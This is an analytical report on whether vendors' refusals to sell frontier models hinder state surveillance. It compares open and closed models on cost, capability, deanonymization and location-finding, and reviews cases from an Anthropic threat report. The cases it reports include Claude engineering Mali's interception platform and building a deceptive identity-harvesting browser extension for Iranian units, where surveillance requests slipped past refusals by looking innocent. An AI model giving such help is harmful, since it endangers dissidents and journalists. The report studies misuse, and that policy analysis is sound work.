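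They also described how to switch: log the agent's calls to the large model, remove sensitive data, group the calls by task and fine-tune a small model for each group. A customer who follows these steps builds the replacement while still using the frontier model. A vendor that refuses a customer at the start prevents them from collecting those logs, but a vendor that ends the contract after a year may be too late to stop the switch.

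Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested the claim in *AgentFloor* by running 16 open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters, along with GPT-5, on 30 tasks they wrote. The tasks span six tiers of difficulty and all use the same eight simple tools on a fixed database. None of the open models was fine-tuned for the tasks. A run passed only if the final answer was correct and the model used the required tools acceptably.

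The best open model, the 26-billion-parameter gemma4:26b, passed 60.0% of its runs and GPT-5 passed 59.6%. Before the analysis, Karmakar and Chatterjee had decided to call two models equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in their pass rates lay within ±10 percentage points. The interval ran from −4.0 to +5.1, so the two models met this standard. But ten points is a generous margin and an average can hide differences between tiers, so the results for each tier matter more. The last column of the table below gives the smallest open model that passed at least 70% of the time, with 95% confidence.

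| Tier | gemma4:26b | GPT-5 | Smallest reliable open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions, no tools | 100% | 80% | 0.6 billion parameters |
| Use one tool | 100% | 98% | 3 billion |
| Use two tools in sequence | 73% | 82% | 2 billion |
| Choose the next step from a result | 53% | 51% | none |
| Combine conflicting sources | 40% | 42% | none |
| Plan many steps under lasting constraints | 0% | 10% | none |

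GPT-5 scored poorly on the easiest tier because of one task, in which it summarised an incident in technical words that the automatic scorer didn't recognise. Karmakar and Chatterjee count this as a real failure because smaller models passed, though a human reader might have scored it higher. If those nine runs had passed, GPT-5 would have led by about three points overall, probably still within the margin.

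The open model was also cheaper per passed task (the cost of a run divided by the share of runs that pass). gemma4:26b cost $0.0022 on a Mac, while GPT-5 cost $0.033, about 15 times as much. GPT-5 cost only about three times as much as the open model on a rented server chip. The open model was also faster, taking 16 seconds per passed task against GPT-5's 41. These figures leave out the cost of finding out which runs failed, which could easily exceed the cost of the model when 40% of runs fail.

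Size was a poor guide to quality. An 8-billion-parameter model in the Ministral family passed 84% of the one-tool runs, while its 14-billion-parameter sibling passed 24%. A buyer who tried only the larger one might wrongly conclude that small models couldn't do the work. A buyer needs to find only one small model that works, but showing that none reaches C therefore requires testing many of them, with some effort at tuning.

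### Where the advantage ends

Small models fall behind most clearly on tasks with many dependent steps. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a ten-step task 82% of the time and a fifty-step task 36% of the time. At 95% per step, those figures drop to 60% and 8%. A three-point difference in accuracy that would hardly matter for sorting messages can therefore decide whether a long task gets done.

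The failures in AgentFloor's hardest tier were more varied than this arithmetic suggests. Gemma4:26b ran out of permitted steps in 41% of its runs and called nonexistent tools in another 36%, while GPT-5 mostly stopped before finishing. Some of these failures have simple fixes. On one task, the 8-billion-parameter Ministral model did all the work but did not submit its answer. An explicit instruction to submit raised its passes from zero in five runs to all five. The same instruction had no effect on the four other models that received it, and all four models told to plan before acting did worse. An agency may therefore need skilled engineers to get a small model to complete long tasks, and the refusal may have deprived it of that help.

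Examples of rare cases are hard to collect. Where 1 post in 100,000 is relevant, analysts would have to read about 10 million random posts to find 100 relevant ones, so the average of 100 labelled examples means little here. They could search by keyword instead, but then they would train the model mainly on posts that contain those keywords, and people who know they are being watched avoid them. Chinese internet users have written "May 35th" for 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen killings, to get past censors. A classifier trained on posts that name the date could do well on its test set and still miss the people the police most want to find. A frontier model whose training data explained the code word might catch it without fine-tuning.

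A small fine-tuned model also loses some of its advantage when the task changes. If the agency becomes interested in fuel prices, a frontier model needs another sentence in its instructions, while the fine-tuned model may need new labels and another round of training. LoRA makes the training quick, so the delay depends mostly on how fast analysts can produce the labels. A small model therefore works well for sorting messages into eight stable categories, but an office that asks new questions every week benefits much more from a general model.

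Some tasks have no labels. An analyst who asks whether anything unusual happened this week can't supply thousands of correct answers, because nobody knows what the unusual thing will be. Most decisions about what to do next also lack labels. Someone can still train a small model on past decisions, but it will repeat past practice.

### Comparing with today's frontier

Many of these studies compare small models with models that are no longer at the frontier. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. GPT-4.1, which the shopping-cart model was compared with, scores 138 on this index, while GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores 158. GPT-5 was nine months old when AgentFloor appeared. None of the studies includes Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models.

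Comparing against newer models would probably change the results for sorting only slightly. Claude Sonnet 5 beat MentalBERT by 1.5 points, and because people post about anxiety in the depression forum, there is a limit to how well any model can guess which forum a post came from. The results for long tasks would probably change more. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two closed models released in April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. GPT-5's 10% on AgentFloor's hardest tier is therefore a poor estimate of the capability users now lose when a vendor refuses them access. Anyone who uses a published comparison should rerun it with the model the vendor is refusing to supply. This is a small job for a few thousand test items.

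The easiest tests can mislead even when the comparison model is current. The tuned shopping-cart model scored 99% and GPT-4.1 scored 100% on a test of only 100 items, but an untuned 3-billion-parameter model scored 96%. When every competent model gets nearly everything right, a test reveals almost nothing about the gap between them. It may still show that a small model clears C for that task, if the buyer's real requests are as simple as the test's.

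### Labels that come from a frontier model

Buyers without labelled data can get their labels from a frontier model. Training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" is called distillation. GPT-4.1 wrote the 3,000 shopping requests used to train and check the small Llama model. *Trained Miniatures* (Bhola, Nandwani and colleagues, 2025) used two GPT and two Claude models to teach students of 1 to 12 billion parameters to write sales emails. People checked the teachers' drafts before the students were trained on them. The paper acknowledges that such a student copies one narrow behaviour and doesn't learn the teacher's general reasoning.

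Results like these don't show that a buyer could have built the programme without the vendor. In principle, a vendor could block a small-model programme by enforcing its terms against training on its model's outputs, even if the programme never used that model in daily operation.

The vendor has little time to act, because the 20,000 messages to be labelled are less than 1% of the agency's traffic for one day. Once they are labelled, the vendor keeps some influence only if the buyer has to return for new labels, so the buyer depends more on the vendor when the target changes quickly.

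An open-weight teacher removes most of this dependence. The agency could rent a large server for a few days, run one of the biggest open models on it and train a small model on its outputs. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation. An open teacher also has a technical advantage, because the agency can read the probabilities it assigns to all possible labels and train the small model to match them, whereas a closed vendor may return only the chosen label.

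The open teacher has to be good at the particular task, though. For example, a student trained on DeepSeek-V3.2's labels from the earlier test of fabricated references would learn to flag most of the genuine references as fabricated. People should therefore label the test set, even if a model labelled the training data, because a test set labelled by the teacher measures only how well the student imitates the teacher.

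The agency may still depend indirectly on vendors of closed models. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. If open models owe part of their quality to closed ones, vendors that got better at preventing distillation could slow the next generation of open teacher models, but they couldn't affect the copies the agency already has.

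### How long the frontier's lead lasts

Where fine-tuning can't close the gap, the buyer can wait for open models to improve. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers hold back some of their best models.

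The lag also varies with the task. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as a closed model from February, but on longer ones only about as well as one from the previous November. This fits AgentFloor, where the frontier's lead was clearest on long tasks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months for reasoning from photographs of furniture assembly.

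These open models are mostly too large for a workstation. For models that fit on a single gaming card costing under $2,500, Epoch AI found a lag of 6 to 12 months, depending on the benchmark. It warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. The estimate, from August 2025, is Epoch's most recent for consumer hardware. It covers general ability, so a small model fine-tuned for one sorting task may have no lag.

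An open model can reach a level of capability only a few months after a closed model did and still be well short of the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates this with scores from another index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level a closed model had reached only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

A buyer with a fixed threshold needs only the level, however far ahead the frontier has moved. Suppose a task needs the general ability of GPT-5, which Epoch AI scores at 150 and which came out in August 2025. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, reached 152 in April 2026. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159, but that didn't make Kimi any worse at the task. If a vendor refuses the buyer at time *t*, and an open model reaches C at time T, the refusal can delay the programme on grounds of capability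 by at most

max(0, T − *t*)

A refusal in August 2025 could have delayed this buyer by about eight months, one in February 2026 by about two, and one in May not at all. These estimates hold only while C does not change. If the people under surveillance start using frontier models to rewrite their messages to look harmless, the classifier has to keep up with those models, and a lag of several months becomes a permanent disadvantage.

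## Working out the cost at full volume

A small model that sorts messages well enough still has to do it several million times a day, and the buyer pays every time. Vendors charge by the token, a fragment of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. They set one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher one for the tokens it writes (output). A year's bill is then:

yearly cost = items per day × tokens per item × price per token × 365 + hosting + storage + staff + review of flagged items

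Arguments about cheap surveillance usually stop at the 365, although the terms after it can be larger.

### A billion messages a day

Suppose an agency uses a model to read one billion messages a day, each 100 tokens long. At an illustrative price of $0.10 per million tokens, this costs $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. At $5 per million tokens, it costs $182.5 million a year. A cascade that runs the cheaper model on every message and the more expensive one on 1% of them costs about $5.5 million a year.

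Real prices in autumn 2026 are further apart. In September, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model, and $10 for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship. Anthropic's product page *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists the same price as Luna's for a model sold for high-volume work such as classification. DeepInfra, which runs open-weight models for customers, charges $0.02 for a small Llama model. Future AGI's *DeepInfra models & pricing* identifies it as Llama 3.1 8B, the model named in the protest-monitoring code that OpenAI found. The table assumes that every model reads 100 tokens and writes a five-token label.

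| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, hosted | $0.02 / $0.04 | $0.8 million |
| GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $4.6 million |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI's middle tier) | $2 / $10 | $91 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $456 million |
| Llama for everything, Astra for 1% | | $5.4 million |
| Luna for everything, Astra for 1% | | $9.1 million |

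Both vendors halve these prices for work that can wait, and OpenAI adds 10% for endpoints that meet FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services. Neither adjustment changes the cost comparison much.

If the Llama model meets the agency's threshold, the agency has no reason to spend $456 million running Astra over the whole stream, even if OpenAI would sell it. A vendor's refusal to allow that use would therefore affect almost no buyers. Refusal matters for the 1% that the Llama and Astra cascade sends to Astra, which also accounts for most of the cascade's cost.

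The cheap model could also be a closed one, though, such as Haiku or Luna. Their vendors' rules cover these models too, so a refusal may well take away the model the agency would have used for most of the work. The agency can replace it with an open model at a fifth of the price, but it loses some accuracy and convenience.

### Instructions, transcription and people

The table leaves out the cost of the instructions. A general model needs the label scheme with every request, and a scheme of 1,000 tokens is ten times as long as the message. At Haiku's price, it would add $36.5 million a year. Anthropic discounts repeated text by up to 90%, which would cut this to about $3.7 million, and the agency could reduce it further by putting many messages in one request. A fine-tuned model has already learned the scheme, so the agency wouldn't have to send it each time. At this volume, the agency would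 have a good reason to fine-tune even if no vendor had refused it anything. It would probably fine-tune an open-weight model, because OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and no longer admits new users.

Transcribing speech costs far more than processing the transcript with a language model. In November 2024 the venture capital firm a16z calculated that a model of GPT-3's class could process everything a person says in a year, at ten hours of talk a day, for about $2. That much talk is 219,000 minutes of audio. Transcribing it would cost about $44 with the cheapest transcription model that DeepInfra lists, at $0.0002 a minute, and nearly $1,000 with OpenAI's standard transcription model. For an agency that listens to telephone calls, the price of the speech model therefore matters more than the price of the language model.

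Checking the flagged messages costs more than running the models. Suppose the cascade sends analysts 100,000 messages a day, or one in 10,000, and each takes 30 seconds to check. That is 833 hours of work a day, which at $50 an hour costs $15.2 million a year, nearly three times the cost of the models. A stronger second stage that halved the flags without missing more real ones would save $7.6 million. Running Astra on 1% of the messages costs about $4.6 million, so it would pay for itself if it achieved that reduction.

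That result could easily change, because strong models often reason at length before answering and vendors charge for the reasoning as output. If Astra wrote 500 tokens about each message instead of five, the 1% would cost $95 million. GLM 5.3, a large open-weight model, would cost about $8.5 million for the same number of tokens at the prices in Doubleword's *Models & Pricing*, or half that if the agency could wait up to 24 hours. A higher price per token doesn't always mean a higher bill. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found that Astra cost about the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol on its coding tests, although CloudZero puts Astra's price per token at 2.5 times Sol's promotional rate. The buyer therefore has to measure tokens per item for each model.

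### Renting machines instead of buying tokens

An agency that runs its own model pays for machines by the hour, whether or not they are busy. If a machine costs G dollars an hour, reads R million tokens an hour at full load and is busy for a share u of the time, then:

cost per million tokens = G / (R × u)

DeepInfra rents out an H100, a widely used Nvidia server chip, for $2.90 an hour. To match a price of $0.10 per million tokens, the chip has to read 29 million tokens an hour, which it should manage easily with a small model. Reading a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 billion operations per token. An H100 can perform roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that peak, it reads 25,000 tokens a second, or 90 million an hour, at a cost of about $0.03 per million tokens. This rough estimate is close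 to what hosts charge for such models.

Idle time raises the cost quickly, to $0.06 per million tokens at half load and to $0.13, more than Haiku's input price, at a quarter. Messages arrive in bursts, so unless an agency can let them queue, it has to rent enough machines for the busiest hour and leave many of them idle at night.

Handling a billion messages a day would take 47 fully loaded H100s, at about $1.2 million a year. With 93 H100s at half load and two engineers at $200,000 each, the total is about $2.8 million, well below the $4.6 million for Haiku without its instructions. Self-hosting is therefore cheaper at this volume even if no vendor refuses the work.

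The agency with a smaller stream, say five million messages a day, would keep one H100 busy for less than six hours a day. Renting the chip all year costs about $25,000, close to the $23,000 or so it would pay for Haiku. But if self-hosting requires the two engineers, a refusal costs this agency around $400,000 a year. On these assumptions, self-hosting becomes cheaper than Haiku at roughly 180 million messages a day. A refusal therefore costs a small buyer more, relative to the size of its programme, than a large one.

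A small buyer can avoid most of this by paying a host by the token, which would cost about $4,000 a year for the Llama model. Like a frontier vendor, the host can set rules and close accounts, but an agency it turned away could use the same weights through another host. DeepInfra and Doubleword both sell access to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example. An agency with its own fine-tuned model may still have to rent whole machines, and one with classified data may not be allowed to use an ordinary host.

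Renting GPUs has also become more expensive. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices as demand for AI surged. IntuitionLabs reported that by October 2026 several providers had raised their list prices and Amazon was charging $6.88 an hour for an on-demand H100. A government office that has to use a particular cloud could easily pay twice DeepInfra's rate. The choice of hardware can affect the cost as much as the choice of model, as shown by the gap between AgentFloor's costs on a Mac and on a rented chip.

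### Watching every camera in the United States

In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, estimated the cost of having a model watch every security camera in the country. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and an open model priced at $0.10 per million tokens. Each camera produces 8,640 frames a day, or 8.64 million tokens, which cost 86 cents to process. That comes to $315 a year per camera and $31.5 billion for all of them, which Patel gives as about $30 billion.

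His price is realistic, since Doubleword offers Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google that can read images, at about $0.08 per million input tokens, which would bring the total to $25 billion. But the estimate leaves out other costs. If the model writes a 50-token note about each frame at $0.50 per million tokens, the bill rises by a quarter. Someone also has to get access to the feeds, many of which belong to shops and households, send the video to the machines and store whatever the agency wants to keep. Even $10 a year per camera for all of that would add $1 billion.

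Processing one frame every ten seconds also limits what the system can detect. A person walks about 14 metres in that time and a car in town covers more than 100, so the model could identify a crowded street but would often miss a number plate. Processing a frame every second would cost $315 billion.

A government could cut this bill sharply. Most cameras film a still scene for most of the day, and ordinary software can discard frames that match the previous one. If that removed 90% of frames, the cost would fall to about $3 billion at today's prices. A small vision model trained only to detect people or vehicles could filter the rest, much as the cheap model does in a text cascade. The government could also start with fewer cameras. At Patel's rates, a city with 50,000 cameras would pay about $16 million a year.

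Capacity may be a tighter limit than money. Processing the full scheme's 36 trillion tokens an hour would take about 400,000 H100s running an 8-billion-parameter model at the speed estimated above. Those chips would draw several hundred megawatts, and a government would have to compete with AI companies for them during a shortage. The billion-message programme needs fewer than a hundred of these chips. Cost therefore barely affects the objection for text, but it matters quite a lot for video.

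### Whether prices fall tenfold a year

Patel expects his $30 billion to become $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two, because a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper every year, and he argues that in the end only a political norm will stand in the way. The camera bill is very sensitive to that rate:

| Yearly price fall | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
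| 10-fold | $31.5 billion | $3.2 billion | $315 million | $3.2 million |
| 5-fold | $31.5 billion | $6.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $50 million |
| 1.7-fold | $31.5 billion | $18.6 billion | $10.9 billion | $3.8 billion |

The best test of the claim is *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025 and so accounts for newer models writing more tokens. For frontier models, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, which puts Patel's figure at the top of the range. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the same range, "very roughly." But when Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their scores on hard science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest-scoring one.

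The slow rate may be the relevant one for cameras, since Patel's argument assumes that a cheap model is already good enough. Other evidence on cheap models' prices is mixed. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices in the cheapest tier halve about every 1.1 years, a 1.9-fold fall each year. The fit is loose, and Du defines the tier as models under $0.50 per million tokens, which limits how far prices within it can appear to fall. Epoch AI recorded Llama 3.1 8B at $0.10 in July 2024. It now costs about $0.025, with input and output combined, so its price has also fallen a little less than twofold a year. That understates progress, because $0.025 now buys better models.

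Anthropic's *Claude 4.5 Haiku* listed a price of $1 per million input tokens. A year later, its more capable successor, now Anthropic's cheapest model, costs a tenth of that. The saving in use seems smaller. eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026) describes the new model as about 75% cheaper to run.

A tenfold fall in the cost of tokens every year until 2030 therefore looks optimistic for a model that only has to describe a street. Epoch AI also warns that below some size a model may be too small to be generally capable, however well its developer trains it. Even if Patel is right about the rate, the tokens will soon cost less than the cables and disks, and the total cost will then fall by less than tenfold a year.

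By contrast, Du found almost no trend in flagship prices, and Yotta Labs (2026) reports that Astra launched at double the previous flagship's list price. The price gap between the cheapest and the best models may well widen, which would give high-volume buyers even more reason to choose cheap ones.

### When the price gap hardly matters

A low-volume task can reverse this. Suppose an intelligence office uses a model to study 200 case files a day, reading 50,000 tokens and writing 5,000 for each. Astra would cost $150 a day, or about $55,000 a year, and Luna about $550 a year. Astra costs a hundred times as much, but if the office employs 20 analysts at $150,000 each, Astra's bill is less than 2% of the payroll. Astra would be worth the extra cost if it saved each analyst ten more minutes a day than Luna did.

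This office would buy the best model it could get, so a vendor's refusal deprives it of a model it would have used. The cost formula is almost no help in measuring that loss, because a substitute's lower price doesn't make up for a missed connection between two files. Building the monitoring software is a similar case, because the tokens cost little compared with the programmers' wages.

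## Applying the test to surveillance of a population

A government that watches a whole population needs software that reads or listens to everyone at a low cost per person. Its officers then do the more expensive work of studying the people the software picks out. Small open models can already do most of the reading. It is less clear whether they can work out who runs an anonymous account or where someone took a photograph. Building the whole system takes a strong coding model or a team of programmers.

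### Reading everyone's messages

Models well below the frontier can do most of the work of transcribing calls, translating them and sorting the results. In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, an open-weight speech model with about 1.5 billion parameters, under the MIT licence. Models that recognise a speaker's voice are usually even smaller.

Searching also takes little computing power, because good open embedding models run on an ordinary computer. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An analyst can therefore search for people planning a march and find messages that never use the word "march".

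Languages with little training data are the main exception. A service that listens to calls in Bambara, the most widely spoken language in Mali, can't expect an open speech model to work as well as it does in French, so it may have to record and label thousands of examples itself. Video is also an exception, because watching every American camera would cost billions of dollars a year.

### Linking accounts and locating people

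After an agency identifies suspicious accounts, it usually wants to know which belong to the same person and where that person is. Anthropic tested models on both tasks in its September 2026 evaluation.

For the linking test, Anthropic had a model write posts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook for people around fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. It turned these into 200 tasks, of which 68 were easy, 68 medium and 64 hard. The hard tasks had more noise, and the people in them took more care to keep their accounts separate. Claude Mythos Preview did best at all three levels. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, kept up with the frontier models on the easy and medium tasks but not on the hard ones.

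A dissident who fears arrest is probably more like the hard cases, so the gap matters more than the average suggests. But even a model that handles only the easy cases saves a lot of labour. The median task contained about 37,000 words, which an analyst would need two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview read and assessed that much in about 11 minutes.

Anthropic tested the models' ability to infer location in two ways. It showed them 6,000 public Flickr photographs without location tags and did not let them use tools. It also gave them a week of posts from each of 1,697 Twitter users, taken from a 2010 collection, and asked them to find each user's home using a search tool.

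| Model | Photographs: median error | Photographs placed within 1 km | Posts: median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |
| GLM 5.2 (open) | – | – | 31.0 km |

K3 looks ten times worse than Mythos Preview at placing photographs when judged by the median, but the gap is much smaller for the share placed within a kilometre, which is the more useful measure for an agency trying to find a person. Out of 1,000 photographs, Mythos Preview would place 237 that closely, Opus 5 would place 180 and K3 would place 167. The agency would still have to work out which guesses were accurate. The surveillance accounts that Anthropic banned had used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so a fair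 estimate of what such users lose should compare K3 with Opus or Sonnet. A user who switched from Opus 5 to K3 would lose about 7% of the close matches, and one who switched from Sonnet 5 would get more than before.

Posts reveal less than photographs do. An estimate that is off by 20 to 30 kilometres usually identifies the right metropolitan area but not the street. Between them, the six models reliably placed only 135 users, or 8%, within a kilometre of home. Of those, 95 had given away their location by naming a campus building, a venue or a street, and another 17 had mentioned things like local transit lines and sports teams or used local slang. A patient human reader could have found most of them, but software can now read everyone's posts that closely. Anthropic suspects that its privacy restrictions on the test held the best models back, and that the gap between frontier and other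 models might be wider with unrestricted web searches.

Anthropic designed these tests and has a stake in the results. It sells closed models, competes with Moonshot, and used the evaluation to argue that safeguards on its own platform are necessary, an argument that is easier to make if open models lag. The results that weaken this argument, such as K3's near-parity with Opus 5 on close matches, are therefore probably the safest to rely on.

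Neither open model is small. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, according to Moonshot AI's official description. SemiAnalysis lists it as compressed to 4 bits per parameter, so the weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes, and storing them takes at least 18 H100 chips. Three servers with eight chips each would cost about $610,000 a year at DeepInfra's rate. GLM 5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis. Anthropic reported no results for small models on these surveillance tasks. The evaluation therefore supports the objection for a national security service, which can easily afford a few servers, but provides almost no evidence about an 8-billion-parameter model on a workstation.

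### Putting a name to an anonymous account

Linking accounts doesn't always reveal who owns them, and the police usually want a name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could find one.

Lermen and colleagues began with 338 users of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, whose profiles linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the names, links and other direct identifiers and gave an AI agent with web search a description of each person. The agent named 226 of them (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. It cost $1 to $4 a person and took minutes, where an investigator might have needed hours. At that price, a state could run the agent on a million accounts for $1 million to $4 million. It would get worse results, because people who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't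 trying to hide, and the researchers say these edited profiles were much easier to identify than most anonymous accounts.

For larger searches, they built a cascade that started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A language model summarised what each person had revealed, and an embedding search found the 100 most similar accounts. Grok 4.1 Fast, a cheap model from xAI, chose the most likely match or none. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then checked that pair and gave a confidence score. The researchers could trade recall for precision by accepting only pairs above a chosen score.

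| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, matching listed facts such as employers and cities | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then GPT-5.2 with low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search, then GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The stronger model's value depends on how many wrong names the agency will accept. If it accepts one in ten, the embedding search alone finds about half as many people as it does with the strong models added, and paying for more reasoning gains nothing. If it accepts only one in a hundred, adding the strong models finds ten times as many people as the search alone.

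Lermen and colleagues name only closed models for their cascades: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and two versions of Google's Gemini 3. Their study doesn't show that an open model can do the same work. One probably can, because CAISI judged the open GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2. If the two are also about equal on this task, a refusal when GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 could have delayed a buyer by about six months, and a refusal today wouldn't delay them at all in reaching this level of performance.

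The study is less convincing about searches in which few people have a match. Most anonymous accounts won't correspond to anyone in the agency's database, and precision usually falls sharply when matches are rare. In a separate experiment with Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues calculated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method would find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision. To reach that precision, the method could wrongly name no more than about one in a million of the accounts without a match, but the researchers tested only 5,000 such accounts. Even with no errors in 5,000, the true error rate could be as high as 0.06%, and then more than 98% of the names would be wrong. A police force could rule out many of the wrong names if it had other records, such as the suspect's age or city.

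Vendors would find this use hard to block because the cascade consists of summarising, searching and ranking, and each request looks like ordinary office work. Lermen and colleagues suggest that vendors could monitor for misuse but doubt this would stop it.

### Mali's interception platform

Anthropic's threat report describes a government that built such a system using a frontier vendor's model. A single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, worked with Mali's state intelligence service. The subscriber used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards, roughly as many as Mali has inhabitants, across all three of the country's mobile networks.

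The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls. Its features include recognising the same voice on different SIM cards, flagging people who use encryption, inferring secret meetings and matching people against the national biometric registry. An intelligence officer can enter any telephone number and get a dossier written by a language model. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, but the consultant had the check for a court order taken out of the dossier component, where it is now off by default. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Mali's security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists.

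Claude designed the software but didn't analyse anyone's communications. The finished platform runs on the service's own machines with local models, which Anthropic doesn't name. Anthropic's ban on the account stopped the consultant's design work on Claude but didn't affect the platform already in use.

The work left to the local models is fairly undemanding. They write a dossier only when an officer asks about a phone number, so one server could probably write all of them. Reading every text message would not take much more. If each SIM card sent ten 100-token texts a day, an 8-billion-parameter model could read them all on about a dozen fully loaded H100s. Speech would cost more. Transcribing five minutes of calls a day for each SIM card would cost about $9 million a year at DeepInfra's lowest price.

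An earlier refusal might have achieved more. Without Claude, the consultant would have needed another coding model or several programmers who understood telephone networks, and Bamako may have few who are free and willing. The platform could have arrived months later or with fewer features. The ban may also cause trouble later, because software that connects to three mobile networks needs repairs whenever an operator changes its equipment. But the intelligence service has time to find someone to make them, since its system already works.

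### What Claude did and what it refused

Anthropic's other surveillance cases involve smaller operations, mostly aimed at exiles and dissidents. The table leaves out Mali, where Anthropic reports no refusals.

| Operation | What Claude did | What Claude refused |
|---|---|---|
| China: recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria | Profiled people by their weaknesses and drafted approaches to them | Several requests, including for covert interrogation and large-scale fake personas |
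| China: police and state security "stability maintenance" | Wrote daily reports, profiled activists and named citizens for "control" | A weekly report, at first |
| China: religious affairs office | Compiled dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | None reported |
| China: contractor monitoring public opinion | Scored 15 to 30 or more articles a day for political sensitivity | None reported |
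| Iran: two units linked to security agencies | Built surveillance tools and analysed 155,216 tweets | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda |
| S2T, a commercial surveillance vendor | Sorted social media users by location, group and politics | None reported |

S2T, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean company, used Claude to read posts in batches of about 25 and assign each writer to one of six groups, such as clerical, military or diaspora. Anthropic closed the account during a pilot and found no evidence that S2T had used the later stages of its system against real targets. S2T is therefore the case in which a ban is most likely to have delayed a whole programme. However, a small model could easily replace Claude here, because sorting people into six groups suits fine-tuning.

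In Iran, Claude mostly refused the wrong part of the work. It turned down open requests for profiling but helped with many of the requests to write surveillance software. One result was a Firefox extension that posed as a prayer-times tool and harvested people's identities from social networks. An open model can read a batch of tweets and describe the writer's politics, so refusing that request barely hinders the unit. Good engineering help is harder to replace, but requests for it look more innocent. A vendor's refusals would matter more if the vendor looked for surveillance software under construction.

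The price of the model hardly mattered in these operations. If each of the Iranian unit's 155,216 tweets is 100 tokens long, reading all 15.5 million tokens would cost less than $2 with Haiku 5.5 and about $155 with GPT-6 Astra. The operations saved money on staff. According to Anthropic, the Chinese religious affairs unit once needed many teams of analysts, and a single office with an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month.

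Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that the company has seen actors move to open-source models when its safeguards or bans caused them too much friction. This is good evidence that some users go ahead after a refusal, particularly since it makes Anthropic's own enforcement look less effective. Klein didn't say how many moved, which models they chose or whether their work got worse, and Anthropic can't easily track someone who has left its platform.

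These users' choice of Claude suggests they got something from it. Chinese state security offices could have downloaded a Chinese open-weight model for free and kept their target lists to themselves. Instead, they sent the lists to an American company that forbids this use and shares what it finds with authorities. Claude may just have been more convenient, or individual officers may have chosen it without asking anyone. But they evidently thought it was worth the risk, so losing access probably set them back, at least modestly.

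### Buying data without a warrant

Claude could write the software for Lakana 360, but only the Malian state could connect it to the country's mobile networks. Access to data often limits surveillance more than access to a model does. Such data can also make a strong model unnecessary. A government with the telephone companies' records doesn't need to guess where people live from their slang, and one that makes people register their SIM cards already has a name for most phone numbers.

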